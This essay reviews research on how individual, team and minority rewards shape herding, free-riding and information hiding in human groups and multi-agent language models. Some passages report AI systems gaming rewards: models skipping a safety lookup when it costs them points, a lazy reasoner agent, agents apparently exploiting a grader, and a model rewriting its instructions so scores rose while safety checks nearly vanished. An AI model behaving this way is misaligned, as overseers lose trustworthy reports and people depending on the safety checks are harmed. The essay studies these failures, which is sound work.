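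(2/3)(8/9) + (1/3)(4/9) = 20/27,

or about 0.74. Agent 3 still thinks the urn is probably mostly blue, and it says "red" because its vote keeps the question open for two more draws. Agents 1 and 2 agree while agent 3 draws the other colour in 2/9 of all cases, and 2/9 times the gain of 2/27 is 4/243. This is exactly the difference between 188/243 and 192/243, so the whole loss in the group of five comes from agent 3's decision to copy.

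Combining individual and group rewards may not be enough to stop agents from following the crowd. The Noisy Channel calculates that if half of agent 3's reward depends on its own answer and half on the group's, it goes back to saying "blue". Saying "red" would halve its own chance of being right, from 2/3 to 1/3, and improve the group's chance by only 2/27. The group's share of the reward would have to exceed 9/11, about 82%, before agent 3 revealed its marble. Li and colleagues split their participants' bonus equally between individual and group rewards, but their participants could also reveal evidence through discussion.

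The reward also works only if agent 3 expects the others to listen. If agents 4 and 5 will say "blue" regardless, blue wins whatever agent 3 says, so agent 3 gains nothing by dissenting. In *Herding with collective preferences*, Ali and Kartik (2012) prove that herding can be an equilibrium even when everyone cares only about the group's decision. In this equilibrium, each agent uses all the evidence so far and answers as if only its own answer mattered. They also cite a proof by Dekel and Piccione that such elections have other equilibria, in which voters ignore earlier votes and large groups pool their information well. Paying agents for the majority's accuracy therefore makes honest early answers possible but doesn't guarantee them.

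Hung and Plott's participants moved towards the better equilibrium, but people don't always think that far ahead. Drehmann and colleagues ran several versions of the task in which a person's pay also depended on how many others made the same choice. Their participants mostly reacted to earlier people's choices and ignored what later people would choose. A reward whose benefits depend on later speakers would do little for agents that reason this way. The Noisy Channel also describes a reward that makes the reasoning simpler by paying everyone for the accuracy of the last agent's answer. Every other agent then does best by announcing its own marble, and the last agent counts them up.

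### An experiment with a map of London

Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, tested the same idea without having people speak in turn. They asked 141 people in 23 groups 16 questions about places in London, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live. Participants saw a map on a shared screen, then privately marked their answer by moving a dot on a phone or tablet. They then saw the map again and answered a second time. For half of the questions, the second map included a star at the average position of the group's first answers.

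Under individual pay, a participant got an entry in a prize draw each time their own second answer fell in the right square of a grid. Under collective pay, everyone got an entry each time the group's average did. Individual pay rewarded accuracy and was not a contest, since one person's correct answer did not stop anyone else from entering the draw.

Seeing the star made people converge under individual pay. Bazazi and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that it reduced the diversity of answers and a 99.6% probability that it increased the error of the group's average. Under collective pay, these probabilities were 73% and 69%, which they treat as little evidence of any effect. They argue that the star gives useful information to people who want to be right themselves, while people who want the group to be right have reason to keep their own opinions in the average.

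This fits Hung and Plott's result, but strong evidence under one kind of pay and weak evidence under the other doesn't directly show that the two differ. When Bazazi and colleagues compared the two kinds of pay overall, they found only a 76% probability that diversity differed and a 65% probability that error did. The feedback also differed. After each question, people on individual pay learned whether their own answer was right, while those on collective pay saw how close the group's average had come, which may by itself have made them think about the group.

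Convergence alone also doesn't explain the larger errors, because if everyone moves halfway towards the average, the average stays the same. For the group's error to grow, some people must have moved more than others. This could happen, for example, if the people whose estimates had kept the average closer to the correct answer were more willing to change them. Convergence does more harm in the urn task, where the group decides by majority vote and copied answers replace independent ones.

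### When individual pay reduces conformity

Other experiments have found that paying people for their own accuracy makes them conform less. In the best-known conformity task, devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, people judge the length of lines after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it in Bern with 210 people and analysed the results of 202. Each participant sat in a row with five actors and answered fifth, aloud. The actors gave the wrong answer in six of the ten tasks. Without pay for accuracy, participants went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's own result. When each right answer earned one Swiss franc, the figure fell to 25%.

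Franzen and Mader also review earlier studies, which disagree:

| Study | Task | Effect of individual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues (1996) | Identifying people seen earlier, easy version | Less conformity |
| Baron and colleagues (1996) | The same, hard version | More conformity |
| Fujita and Mori (2017) | Judging lines | Conformity disappeared |
| Bhanot and Williamson (2020) | Trivia, with the most popular answer shown | More conformity |
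| Andersson and colleagues | Predicting stock prices | Less conformity |

Differences in how good a participant's own evidence is compared with the crowd's explain much of the conflict. Suppose two people give the same answer and each is right two times in three, so the odds are 4 to 1 that their answer is correct. A participant whose own contrary evidence is also right two times in three has odds of only 2 to 1 and should follow them. A participant who can see the lines clearly and is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and should keep their own answer. An individual accuracy reward gives each participant a stronger reason to choose the answer with the better odds, so it increases copying in the first case and reduces it in the second.

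In Asch's task, people can usually see the right answer, and the crowd is deliberately wrong. On the London map, most people were guessing, and the group's average was useful. The trivia questions resemble the map. Baron and colleagues found both effects within one experiment by changing only the difficulty, but their sample was small, with 90 people across four conditions, and they paid $20 only to the top 12% of participants, which is a relative reward. The stock-price result is harder to explain this way, because few people have good private evidence about stock prices. It would fit better if the participants also thought that the crowd knew no more than they did.

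People also conform for different reasons in the two tasks. In Asch's task, they had to contradict a row of strangers aloud, and some presumably gave an answer they didn't believe. Money for right answers compensates them for the embarrassment of disagreeing. Participants in London moved a dot in private, so they had little reason to follow the star unless they thought it was informative. Paying for accuracy should reduce conformity that comes from avoiding embarrassment and increase conformity that comes from thinking others are informative.

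Finally, the studies make different comparisons. Franzen and Mader, Baron and colleagues, and Bhanot and Williamson compared paying for accuracy with not paying for it, so their results don't show whether individual pay produces more copying than group pay. Fujita and Mori's is the only study in the table that Franzen and Mader describe as comparing individual with group rewards. Its result conflicts with Bazazi and colleagues', but it had only ten people in the key individual-reward condition, and some participants may have noticed the trick that made them see different lines from the others. Hung and Plott's and Bazazi and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about the choice between individual and team rewards, at least where each agent's own evidence is weak.

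### Paying people who are right when most are wrong

A designer who wants independent answers can also reward them directly. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) models a large population that predicts a yes-or-no outcome by majority vote. The outcome depends on many independent factors, some more important than others. Each agent can watch only one factor and votes according to that factor. Agents that earn little imitate agents that earn more, so the rewards gradually determine which factors the population watches. In this model, agents herd when they choose which factor to watch, before anyone has announced an answer.

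Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on four factors, each equally likely to point either way, and the first counts double. An agent watching the first factor is right 7/8 of the time, because only the other three together can outweigh it. An agent watching any of the others is right 5/8 of the time. If each agent is rewarded for its own accuracy, they all end up watching the first factor, so the group is right 7/8 of the time, no better than a single agent.

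Mann and Helbing's "minority reward" goes to an agent only if it is right and fewer than half of the others are. In the example, agents watching the first factor get no reward, since they are always in the majority. An agent that switches to another factor is rewarded in the 1/8 of cases where the crowd is wrong. Agents keep switching as long as the group makes mistakes. If two fifths of them watch the first factor and one fifth watch each of the others, the vote gives each factor its true weight and the group is always right.

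Mann and Helbing simulated this with up to 10,000 factors and compared it with an individual accuracy reward and a "market reward", a fixed sum that the agents with the right answer share equally. The market reward is a relative reward, and they regard it as close to how prediction markets pay. With 10,000 factors, they found:

| Reward | Where the agents look | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | Almost all at the most important factor | Lower than under market rewards |
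| Market | Only at the top 10% of factors | About 65% |
| None (attention spread evenly) | Equally at all factors | About 80% |
| Minority | At every factor, in proportion to its importance | Close to 100% |

Competition for a fixed prize increased diversity, but by less than assigning agents evenly to factors. A developer who controls which evidence each AI agent reads can assign them evenly without any reward.

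Agents receive the minority reward only when the majority is wrong, so they earn less as the group improves. This problem doesn't appear in the simulations because Mann and Helbing rescaled the rewards to keep the average constant. In practice, a designer would have to make the rare rewards very large to keep agents motivated.

The minority reward also gives agents a reason to withhold information, because an agent with the right answer earns nothing if it persuades most of the others. Agents in the model can't withhold facts, since they never send one another any. In a hidden profile task, the minority reward could preserve diversity and still leave the group with the wrong answer.

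### A smaller reward for each repeated answer

Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, studies agents that answer one after another and hear the earlier answers. An agent on its own is right two times in three, as in the urn, although the strength of its evidence varies. When the agents earn a fixed reward for being right, groups of 25 tend to agree almost unanimously, usually on the right answer but sometimes on the wrong one. The average agent is right more often than it would be alone, but the majority is right less often than it would be if the agents answered independently.

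Mann's solution is to divide the reward for a right answer by *q*/(1 − *q*) for each earlier agent that gave the same answer, where *q* is the probability that a lone agent is right. If *q* is 2/3, the divisor is 2, so each repetition halves the reward.

The same scheme works in the urn. After two "blue" answers, a right "blue" is worth ¼ of a point and a right "red" is worth a full point. For agent 3, the expected rewards are:

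| Agent 3's marble | Expected reward for "blue" | Expected reward for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| Blue | 8/9 × 1/4 = 2/9 | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 |

Agent 3 now earns more by naming the colour it drew, whichever colour that is, because the discount exactly cancels the persuasive effect of the earlier answers. Its answer is informative again, and so are all the later ones. The total reward also can't exceed two points, however many agents take part.

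Individual agents become less accurate, however. With five agents, the majority's accuracy rises from about 77% (188/243) to 79% (192/243), but the average agent's falls from about 72% to 67%. In a very large group, the majority goes from being right 80% of the time to almost always, while the average agent's accuracy falls from about 80% to 67%. This is worthwhile if the user sees only the majority's answer, but not if each agent acts on its own answer, as when several agents each advise a different customer.

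The designer must also know roughly how hard the question is, because *q* determines the right discount. Mann finds that the scheme tolerates a fair amount of error, especially with larger groups and easier questions. A discount that is somewhat too weak or too strong still makes the majority more accurate than a fixed reward does, but one that is far too strong makes it less accurate. A very mild discount also improves individual accuracy slightly, since early agents then reveal more for later ones to use. Paying a premium for repeated answers, as in the third of Hung and Plott's experiments, makes the majority much less accurate.

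The discount depends only on answers agents have already heard, so they don't need to predict what later speakers will do, as they would if they were paid for the majority's accuracy. That makes it better suited to the short-sighted participants whom Drehmann and colleagues observed. One of their treatments used a simpler version, in which people paid a fixed charge for each earlier person who had made the same choice. In theory, the charge lets cascades start but breaks them once enough people have joined.

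The discount also affects what evidence agents would share if they could communicate before answering. An agent loses no reward by helping one that answers later, as under any individual accuracy reward. But helping one that answers earlier can halve the helper's own reward, so the last agent in the sequence has the most reason to withhold its evidence until it answers.

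## What goes wrong when every agent receives the same reward?

When agents compete for rewards, each has a reason to withhold information. A team reward removes that reason, but if finding evidence takes effort, an agent may do better to leave the search to the others. It may even gain by hiding evidence it already has. During training, agents can also stop contributing although idling gains them nothing, because a shared score contains little information about what each agent did.

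### Why splitting the proceeds weakens effort

Economists call the temptation to slack when nobody can observe effort "moral hazard". The standard analysis for groups is Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose each of five agents chooses an effort *e*, which adds *e* to the team's output and costs the agent *e*²/2. An agent that kept everything it added would choose an effort of 1, the point where a little more effort costs as much as it produces. If the five split the output equally, each keeps a fifth of what it adds and chooses an effort of 0.2. Each then earns 0.18 after costs, compared with 0.5 if all five had chosen 1.

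*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that no other way of dividing the output fixes this. Only the total is visible, so when output drops, nobody can tell who slacked. To deter everyone, the rule must cut each agent's reward by about as much as the lost output was worth. With five agents, the cuts add up to about five times the loss, but a rule that always distributes exactly what the team produces can cut the total reward only by the amount of the loss.

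A rule that sometimes leaves money unpaid can solve this problem. In the example, each agent could receive 0.6 if output reaches 5 and nothing otherwise. Working costs 0.5, so an agent that expects the others to work gains 0.1 by working too. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with a partly separate owner an advantage over partnerships. However, an agent that expects the others to idle can't reach the target alone, so it idles too. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that paying out everything can also work if the output has enough separately measured dimensions. For three or more agents that each choose a single level of effort, two dimensions are usually enough.

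A training program can credit every agent with the team's whole output because it has no fixed sum to divide. An agent that received the whole output minus its own costs would choose an effort of 1. Holmstrom's problem returns when agents split real money or computing time, as workers do. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* uses payroll records from a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams, and attributes two thirds of the bonus system's inefficiency to incentives and free-riding within teams.

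### One vote in five

Free-riding can persist even when every member receives the full reward. Suppose five agents answer a question by majority vote. An agent that investigates is right 80% of the time, and one that guesses is right 50% of the time. If the other four all investigate, the fifth agent's vote matters only when they split two against two, which has a probability of

6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.154.

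Investigating raises the fifth agent's expected reward by 0.3 under an individual accuracy reward of one point, but by only 0.3 × 0.154, or about 0.046, under a team reward of one point each. If investigating costs 0.1, the agent investigates under the individual reward and guesses under the team reward, even though investigating would raise the five members' combined expected reward by about 0.23 before subtracting the cost.

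An agent's vote matters more when its colleagues are also guessing, so free-riding limits itself:

| Other agents that investigate | Chance that this agent's vote decides | Gain in team reward if it investigates | Group's accuracy if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.113 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.113 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.099 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.072 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.046 | 94% |

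If investigating takes 0.1 off an agent's reward, an agent investigates only if at most one other agent does. Two agents end up investigating and three guess, so the group is right 73% of the time. A single agent investigating alone would be right 80% of the time. Tripling the team reward would solve the problem, because even the fifth agent to investigate would then gain 0.138, which is more than the 0.1 it loses.

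A shared reward gives each member less reason to investigate as the group grows, because one vote is less likely to decide the outcome. In a group of eleven where the other ten members all investigate, the remaining member's vote decides the outcome with a probability of only 0.026. For this reason, the economist Nicola Persico argued in 2004 for limiting the size of committees. In the cascade experiments, paying people according to the majority's accuracy made them reveal more of their evidence, but they received that evidence for free, so the experiments didn't test whether they would investigate.

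Some language models free-ride almost exactly as the theory predicts. In July 2026, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tested whether models would give up a sure reward to look up a safety fact for another agent. In one version, a scripted partner always did its part, and success was worth one point to the pair. The model lost 0.35 points plus a fee by looking up the fact, so it gained only if its share of the point was larger than this total loss. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the fact when its share was just too small and always did when its share was just large enough. Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same.

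Other models were more generous. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fact in 46% of the decisions where doing so would lose it points, and Fable 5 did so in 98%, though both understood the payoffs. In some of their explanations, they accepted the loss to protect the other agent. Fable 5 was less generous when it played the whole game without a scripted partner. It then looked up the fact 56% of the time when there was no fee and never at a fee of 0.40.

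### Hiding bad news to keep colleagues working

Members of a team can also gain by concealing what they know. Blanes i Vidal and Möller's *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams* models a group that chooses between two projects, works on the chosen one and splits the revenue. Before the choice, each member may receive proof of which project is better, and can show it to the others or hide it. Everyone wants the better project, but people work harder on a project they believe in.

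Suppose two members split the revenue equally. Revenue is the project's productivity times their combined effort, and effort again costs *e*²/2, so each member's best effort is half the productivity it expects. Both members favour project A, which they think has a productivity of 1 with 80% probability and 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.88. One of them then finds proof that A's productivity is 0.4 and project B's is 0.5.

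If the informed member shares this, they both work on B with an effort of 0.25. If it stays silent, they work on A. The informed member puts in 0.2, and the colleague, who still expects 0.88, puts in 0.44.

| Informed member's choice | Informed member earns | Colleague earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the news | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Hides the news | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.139 |

The informed member gains by hiding the news because it receives half of what the colleague's extra effort produces without exerting that effort itself. It would share the news only if B's productivity were above about 0.54. It always shares good news about the favourite, because such news makes the others work harder without changing the choice.

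A member gains most from hiding bad news when colleagues expect openness, because colleagues who suspect concealment no longer find silence reassuring. Even so, Blanes i Vidal and Möller show that the team may choose A when every member privately knows that B is better. Concealment can help the team, because the extra effort it produces offsets some free-riding. If B's productivity were 0.41, the two members would earn more in total with the news hidden. But members conceal more often than is good for the team, unless their efforts strongly reinforce one another.

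An obvious remedy is to pay for disclosure. In the model, a member who is the only one to report the bad news collects a payment from the others. In the example, a payment of 0.015 would be enough, well below the 0.063 that the news is worth to the colleague. But colleagues won't pay more than they expect to earn from the project. If the favourite had looked far better than either project turns out to be, the most they would pay is too little to induce disclosure.

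Another remedy is to let an outsider choose, who picks B unless someone shows evidence for A. Members can then no longer get A, the favourite, chosen by staying silent, so they share everything they know. The drawback is that the outsider picks B when nobody has any evidence, even though A was the better bet. The team can make this happen less often by giving the outsider the decision only some of the time.

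With equal shares, larger teams conceal more information. In the example, B's productivity must exceed 0.54 before a member of a pair speaks up, and 0.58 in a team of five. By contrast, Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2016), in *Project selection and execution in teams*, look for the best possible rules instead of assuming fixed shares, and find that the conditions for choosing the right project and the right efforts can become easier to meet as the team grows.

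The argument applies to AI agents only if they work less on projects they find less promising. If an agent puts the same effort into every task, the other agents have no reason to hide bad news from it.

### When a team bonus helps

Group pay also has advantages. *Team-Based Incentives in Problem-Solving Organizations* (Kim and Vikander, 2011) describes an employer whose agents work separately on the same problem. The employer can pay a bonus to whoever solves it, or pay everyone a bonus if anyone does. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of success in any period, and trying costs each of them 1. An individual bonus must be at least 10 to cover that cost. If all five try, someone succeeds in 41% of periods, so a team bonus of about 2.4 each is enough.

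An agent can idle and still collect the team bonus whenever a colleague succeeds. But in Kim and Vikander's model, agents can see one another's effort, and they all stop working if one of them idles. This threat deters idling by agents that care enough about future bonuses, though the employer still has to pay somewhat more than the cost of the work.

The team bonus is worth this extra expense only when no court can enforce the employer's promise. An employer that suddenly owes a large sum may then prefer to break its word and lose its workforce. Team bonuses are a more believable promise when problems are hard to solve, because they total about 12 whenever anyone succeeds, while individual bonuses could total 50 in a lucky period.

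Automatic rewards in training don't have this trust problem. The agents' ability to watch one another is more relevant to AI. In the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained in late 2026, any agent could read a teammate's full working record. The researchers also tested their model in a game where agents could keep tokens or contribute them to a common pool. At the end of training, the agents contributed about half their tokens when nobody could punish them, and around 95% when others could. If this result holds for other models, months of training with a shared reward would be a poor substitute for enforcement, though Zarov and colleagues tested only their own model.

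### Learning from a shared score

The argument so far assumes that agents know how much they benefit from their own effort, but the training procedure has to estimate this by trial and error.

Even if investigating carries no penalty in the earlier five-agent vote, so that all the agents have exactly the same goal, training still has to detect that investigating works better than guessing. Under an individual accuracy reward, one agent's average score rises from 50% to 80% when it investigates. Under a team reward, it rises only from 89.6% to 94.2%, because the other four are usually right anyway. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, training needs about 18 trials of each behaviour under the individual reward and about 280 under the team reward. In the meantime, it strengthens guessing almost as often as investigating. The other agents also change as they learn, so earlier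 trials become a worse guide to the current team.

Zarov and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, trained only its coordinating agent and left the helpers fixed, citing instability and the difficulty of dividing credit. Zarov and colleagues found that a shared reward can be enough. Their model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps.

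Two features of their training may have helped. Each update used 16 attempts at each of at least 200 tasks, which averages out much of the noise, although they did not test this separately. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than allowed, so the model did not have to learn from the shared score alone that hiring other agents was useful.

### Lazy agents

Researchers call an agent lazy when it contributes almost nothing while its teammates do the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in ReMA, a system for solving maths problems in which one model plays two roles. A planner breaks the problem down and checks progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. Both receive the same reward for a correct final answer.

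In one of their examples, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520. The reasoner replied with a blank, then gave 2,520 as the final answer when the planner ended the discussion. The reasoner could have found the right answer, 1,260, by checking the letters.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by hiding each step from the model and recording how much its prediction of the next step changed. Before training, both roles substantially influenced the prediction, but during training the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, and instructing the agents to avoid trivial replies raised it only to 75.6%.

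They attribute the problem to a flaw in the training formula, which divides the credit for each attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed, each turn is weighted ½ in the first and ¼ in the second. Training therefore more strongly reinforces the choices that led to the shorter exchange. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns.

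This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues state that short attempts also receive a smaller penalty when they fail, but their formula makes this penalty larger. The formula should therefore favour laziness mainly on problems that the planner can solve alone.

To fix this, they stopped dividing by the number of turns and gave each step extra credit for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. They also let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earned a reward if ignoring the old work made the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one.

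The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024:

| Model size (parameters) | Single agent, trained | Two agents, original training | Two agents, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

With the original training, two agents performed worse than one at every model size. The remedy reversed this. The original 7-billion-parameter system's reward also dropped to zero after 150 training steps, while the corrected system kept improving.

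Fixing the formula was not enough. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 45.3% when Zhang and colleagues removed the credit for influence, and to 47.9% when they instead restored the division by turns. Rewarding influence is risky in principle, since a misleading step can influence another agent as much as a helpful step can. But when Zhang's team had a separate model grade the quality of each turn, training collapsed within about 30 steps. They suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the grader.

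### Self-interest or a weak signal?

Agents can idle for different reasons that need different remedies, even though the behavior looks the same. GPT-5.6 Sol knew the payoffs and declined to help when helping would lower its own payoff. ReMA's reasoner had nothing to gain by idling, since its reward included no penalty for effort and depended on the same final answer as the planner's. One way to tell the two causes apart is to remove any penalty for effort, since agents that still idle aren't doing so out of self-interest.

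A larger team reward makes a self-interested agent work, as in the vote of five. It does little for a weak signal, because the noise grows with the reward. More training data averages out the noise, but a self-interested agent also learns more reliably that it is better off idling. Crediting each agent only for its own steps gives a clearer signal but can set the agents' interests against each other, as it did with the two chefs in the simulated kitchen. Contribution rewards are meant to avoid both problems.

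Agents with the same interests can also fail because they don't trust one another. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies of their model play a game in which each could take a safe payoff or join a hunt that gave a larger one, but only if at least six joined. During training, the share that joined fell from 98% to 56%. The agents focused increasingly on the risk that too few others would join, but their reasoning did not become more selfish.

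A team's score can rise even when agents aren't sharing information. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* also let the model Muse Spark 1.1 rewrite its own instructions to raise the score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents looked up the safety fact fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the most valuable-looking option was always the unsafe one, so the new instructions told agents to pick the second most valuable. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one instead, agents never succeeded with the new instructions but always succeeded with the original ones.

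## How do human groups share information under individual and group pay?

In group discussions, people leave out facts that only they know, even when nobody gains by hiding them. An experiment on pay therefore has to compare reward schemes, because facts left out under a single scheme might have been left out anyway.

### Silence without a conflict of interest

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985. *Le traitement motivé de l'information dans la prise de décision en groupe* (Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2012) describes their task, in which three students choose between two candidates for a university council. As in the earlier example with three agents, candidate A is better, but each student's own facts favour B. When every student had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When each student had only some of the facts, 18% did, even though participants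 knew that others might have different information.

Lu and colleagues later pooled the results of 65 hidden profile experiments in a meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that hidden profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the facts.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, including 23 results on how groups divided their discussion between shared and private facts. The correlation for those results was 0.69 after correction for measurement error, where 0 would mean equal time for both. They convert this to a gap of 1.38 standard deviations, which is already very large, though the usual formula, 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), gives about 1.9.

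Chance alone produces some of this bias. Suppose each member mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others. A group of *n* then mentions a shared fact with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

but a private fact only with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.4, a group of three mentions 78% of the shared facts and 40% of the private ones. A group of six mentions 95% of the shared facts and still only 40% of the private ones. Stasser and Titus proposed this explanation in 1987. Private facts also fare worse after someone has mentioned them, because nobody else can vouch for them. Toma and colleagues cite an experiment with groups of four, whose members repeated a fact twice as often if two of them had held it from the start.

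Groups can also choose wrongly after members have shared all the facts. In a 2003 experiment that Toma and colleagues describe, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people read an invented discussion that contained all the information they needed to choose correctly. The readers had no colleagues to please or outdo, but they still tended to choose wrongly, apparently because they were reluctant to give up their first preference. A wrong group decision is therefore poor evidence that members withheld information.

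Toma and colleagues doubt that the classic experiments were free of conflict. Researchers assumed that participants were cooperating, but some may have cared more about their own goals than about the group's decision. If so, participants in these experiments keep some information to themselves for strategic reasons. The calculation above shows only that people can leave information unshared without such a motive.

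### Making group members compete

More cooperative groups also share more information. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.57, but mostly from studies that asked members how cooperatively their team had shared information. The two measures therefore partly overlap, and experiments that create rivalry are better evidence.

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, had 90 psychology students in France investigate a road accident in groups of three. Each group had four suspects and 28 facts. All three students knew 19 of the facts, and each student alone knew three others. Each student's facts pointed to a different innocent suspect. For example, the student whose facts pointed to Mr X was the only one who knew that the culprit was a man, which cleared Mrs Y, whom another student suspected.

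The students knew which of their facts were private, so they could withhold them deliberately. In a pilot study, other students rated the private facts as more important than the shared ones (6.9 against 5.5 on a nine-point scale). Everyone took part for course credit, and half the groups were instructed to cooperate and the other half to compete.

Students in competing groups withheld more private facts, but the difference for shared facts was not significant. They were also more reluctant to abandon the group's initial suspects and found the culprit less often. A second experiment produced the same results and linked them to mistrust among the competitors.

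Based on their statistical analysis, Toma and Butera attribute the worse decisions to the reluctance to drop suspects, not to the withholding. Withholding could still be harmful, because the two behaviours overlap. A student who says "the culprit is a man, so it can't be Mrs Y" shares a private fact and challenges a colleague's suspect in the same sentence. Thirty groups are also too few to separate such closely related causes with much confidence. A more cautious reading is that facts help little unless someone draws the conclusion from them.

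Rivals can also lie. In *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*, Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) argue that earlier research had neglected how important each piece of information was. They devised a game in which players can reveal, withhold or falsify facts that differ in importance and in whether others already know them. In three experiments, people with pro-social motives honestly revealed facts that were both private and important, while selfish people hid them or lied about them. Because the experiments compared motives, they don't show which payment scheme an employer should choose, but they do suggest that the same scheme could work differently on different people.

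### Paying pairs to share or to win

Berg and colleagues used real money to test the effect of pay. They paired 100 people, and each pair had to reconstruct a database of four entries. Each entry recorded whether people with a certain nationality and language were "targets". In the simpler version, each player saw two of the four entries and chose how many to send to the other player, paying $1 per entry sent. Players filled in the entries by hand, so they could also send false ones.

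Under cooperative pay, both players received $12 if either of them got the whole database right. Under tournament pay, the first player to get it right received $24. The table shows what each player could expect to earn in one round, assuming that a guess at a missing entry is right half the time and that each player is equally likely to finish first if both are right. For comparison, the last column adds an individual accuracy reward of $12 that Berg and colleagues did not test.

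| Who sends both entries | Cooperative pay | Tournament pay | Individual accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | $10, $10 | $10, $10 | $10, $10 |
| Only player 1 | $10, $12 | $1, $21 | $1, $12 |
| Neither | $5.25, $5.25 | $5.25, $5.25 | $3, $3 |

In the tournament, a player earns more by staying silent whatever the partner does, although both earn more if both share. Staying silent earns the player an extra $11 if the partner shares and $4.25 if the partner doesn't. Under cooperative pay, a player whose partner is silent gains $4.75 by sharing. If the partner shares, the player can still save $2 by free-riding, because one sender is enough. Under individual accuracy pay, a player also earns more by staying silent, but only by the $2 that the messages cost.

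People shared far more in tournaments than this calculation predicts:

| Entries each player held | Average sent under cooperative pay | Average sent under tournament pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with no overlap | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| Four, with likely overlap | 1.72 | 1.14 |

Players got the whole database right about half the time under tournament pay, and 15 to 20 percentage points more often under cooperative pay. They rarely sent false entries, but did so more often under tournament pay.

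Under the table's assumptions, lying to a trusting partner can raise a player's expected earnings, although Berg and colleagues consider lying irrational in this game because silence is free and a lie costs $1. If the partner sends both entries, a silent player expects $21, because the partner may still guess the rest and finish first. One false entry that the partner believes prevents this and raises the player's expected earnings to $23. Some of the lying in tournaments may therefore have been calculated.

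Reciprocity helps explain why people shared at all in tournaments. Each pair played 16 rounds together before changing partners, so a player who shared nothing in one round risked getting nothing in the next. Under both kinds of pay, players sent between 0.2 and 0.4 more entries for each additional entry their partner had sent in the previous round.

Berg and colleagues argue that cooperative pay works mainly by making people punish bad behaviour. In the simpler version, players who had received a false entry in the previous round sent 0.43 fewer entries under cooperative pay, but only 0.02 fewer under tournament pay. The results from the version with four entries each make this explanation doubtful. In that version, receiving a false entry had no detectable effect under either scheme, yet cooperative pay increased sharing by more than in the simpler version (0.58 entries compared with 0.33).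 A simpler explanation is that the payoffs affect sharing directly, though this doesn't explain why tournament players shared so much.

Doubling the number of entries players held did not clearly increase sharing under cooperative pay, and it reduced sharing in tournaments. Under cooperative pay, players who already had most of the database tended to stop sending entries. This was partly sensible, because their partners already had many of the extra entries.

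These experiments support the claim that relative rewards make people withhold information. They don't show whether individual accuracy rewards do the same, because neither Toma and Butera nor Berg and colleagues tested them.

### Adding a bonus to team pay

Many employers combine individual and group pay. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?* (Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues, 2024) tested one such combination in Innsbruck in 2017 and 2018, with teams of four whose members differed in ability. Every member earned the same amount for each unit the team produced. In some versions, one member also won a bonus, and each member's chance of winning equaled their share of the team's output. Members chose how much to work and how much to help or sabotage each colleague, and both helping and sabotage took effort.

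This example illustrates their model's prediction for four members of equal ability. Each member earns 1 per unit of team output, so each receives 16 in team pay. An activity at level *e* costs *e*²/2.

| Bonus | Own work | Help to each colleague | Output per member | Cost of effort per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 12.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.24 |
| 64 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 96 | 5.5 | −0.5 (sabotage) | 4 | 15.5 |

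The bonus makes everyone work harder on their own tasks, but each person loses help from three colleagues, which exactly cancels the gain. The employer pays more for the same output, and the workers put in more effort to produce it.

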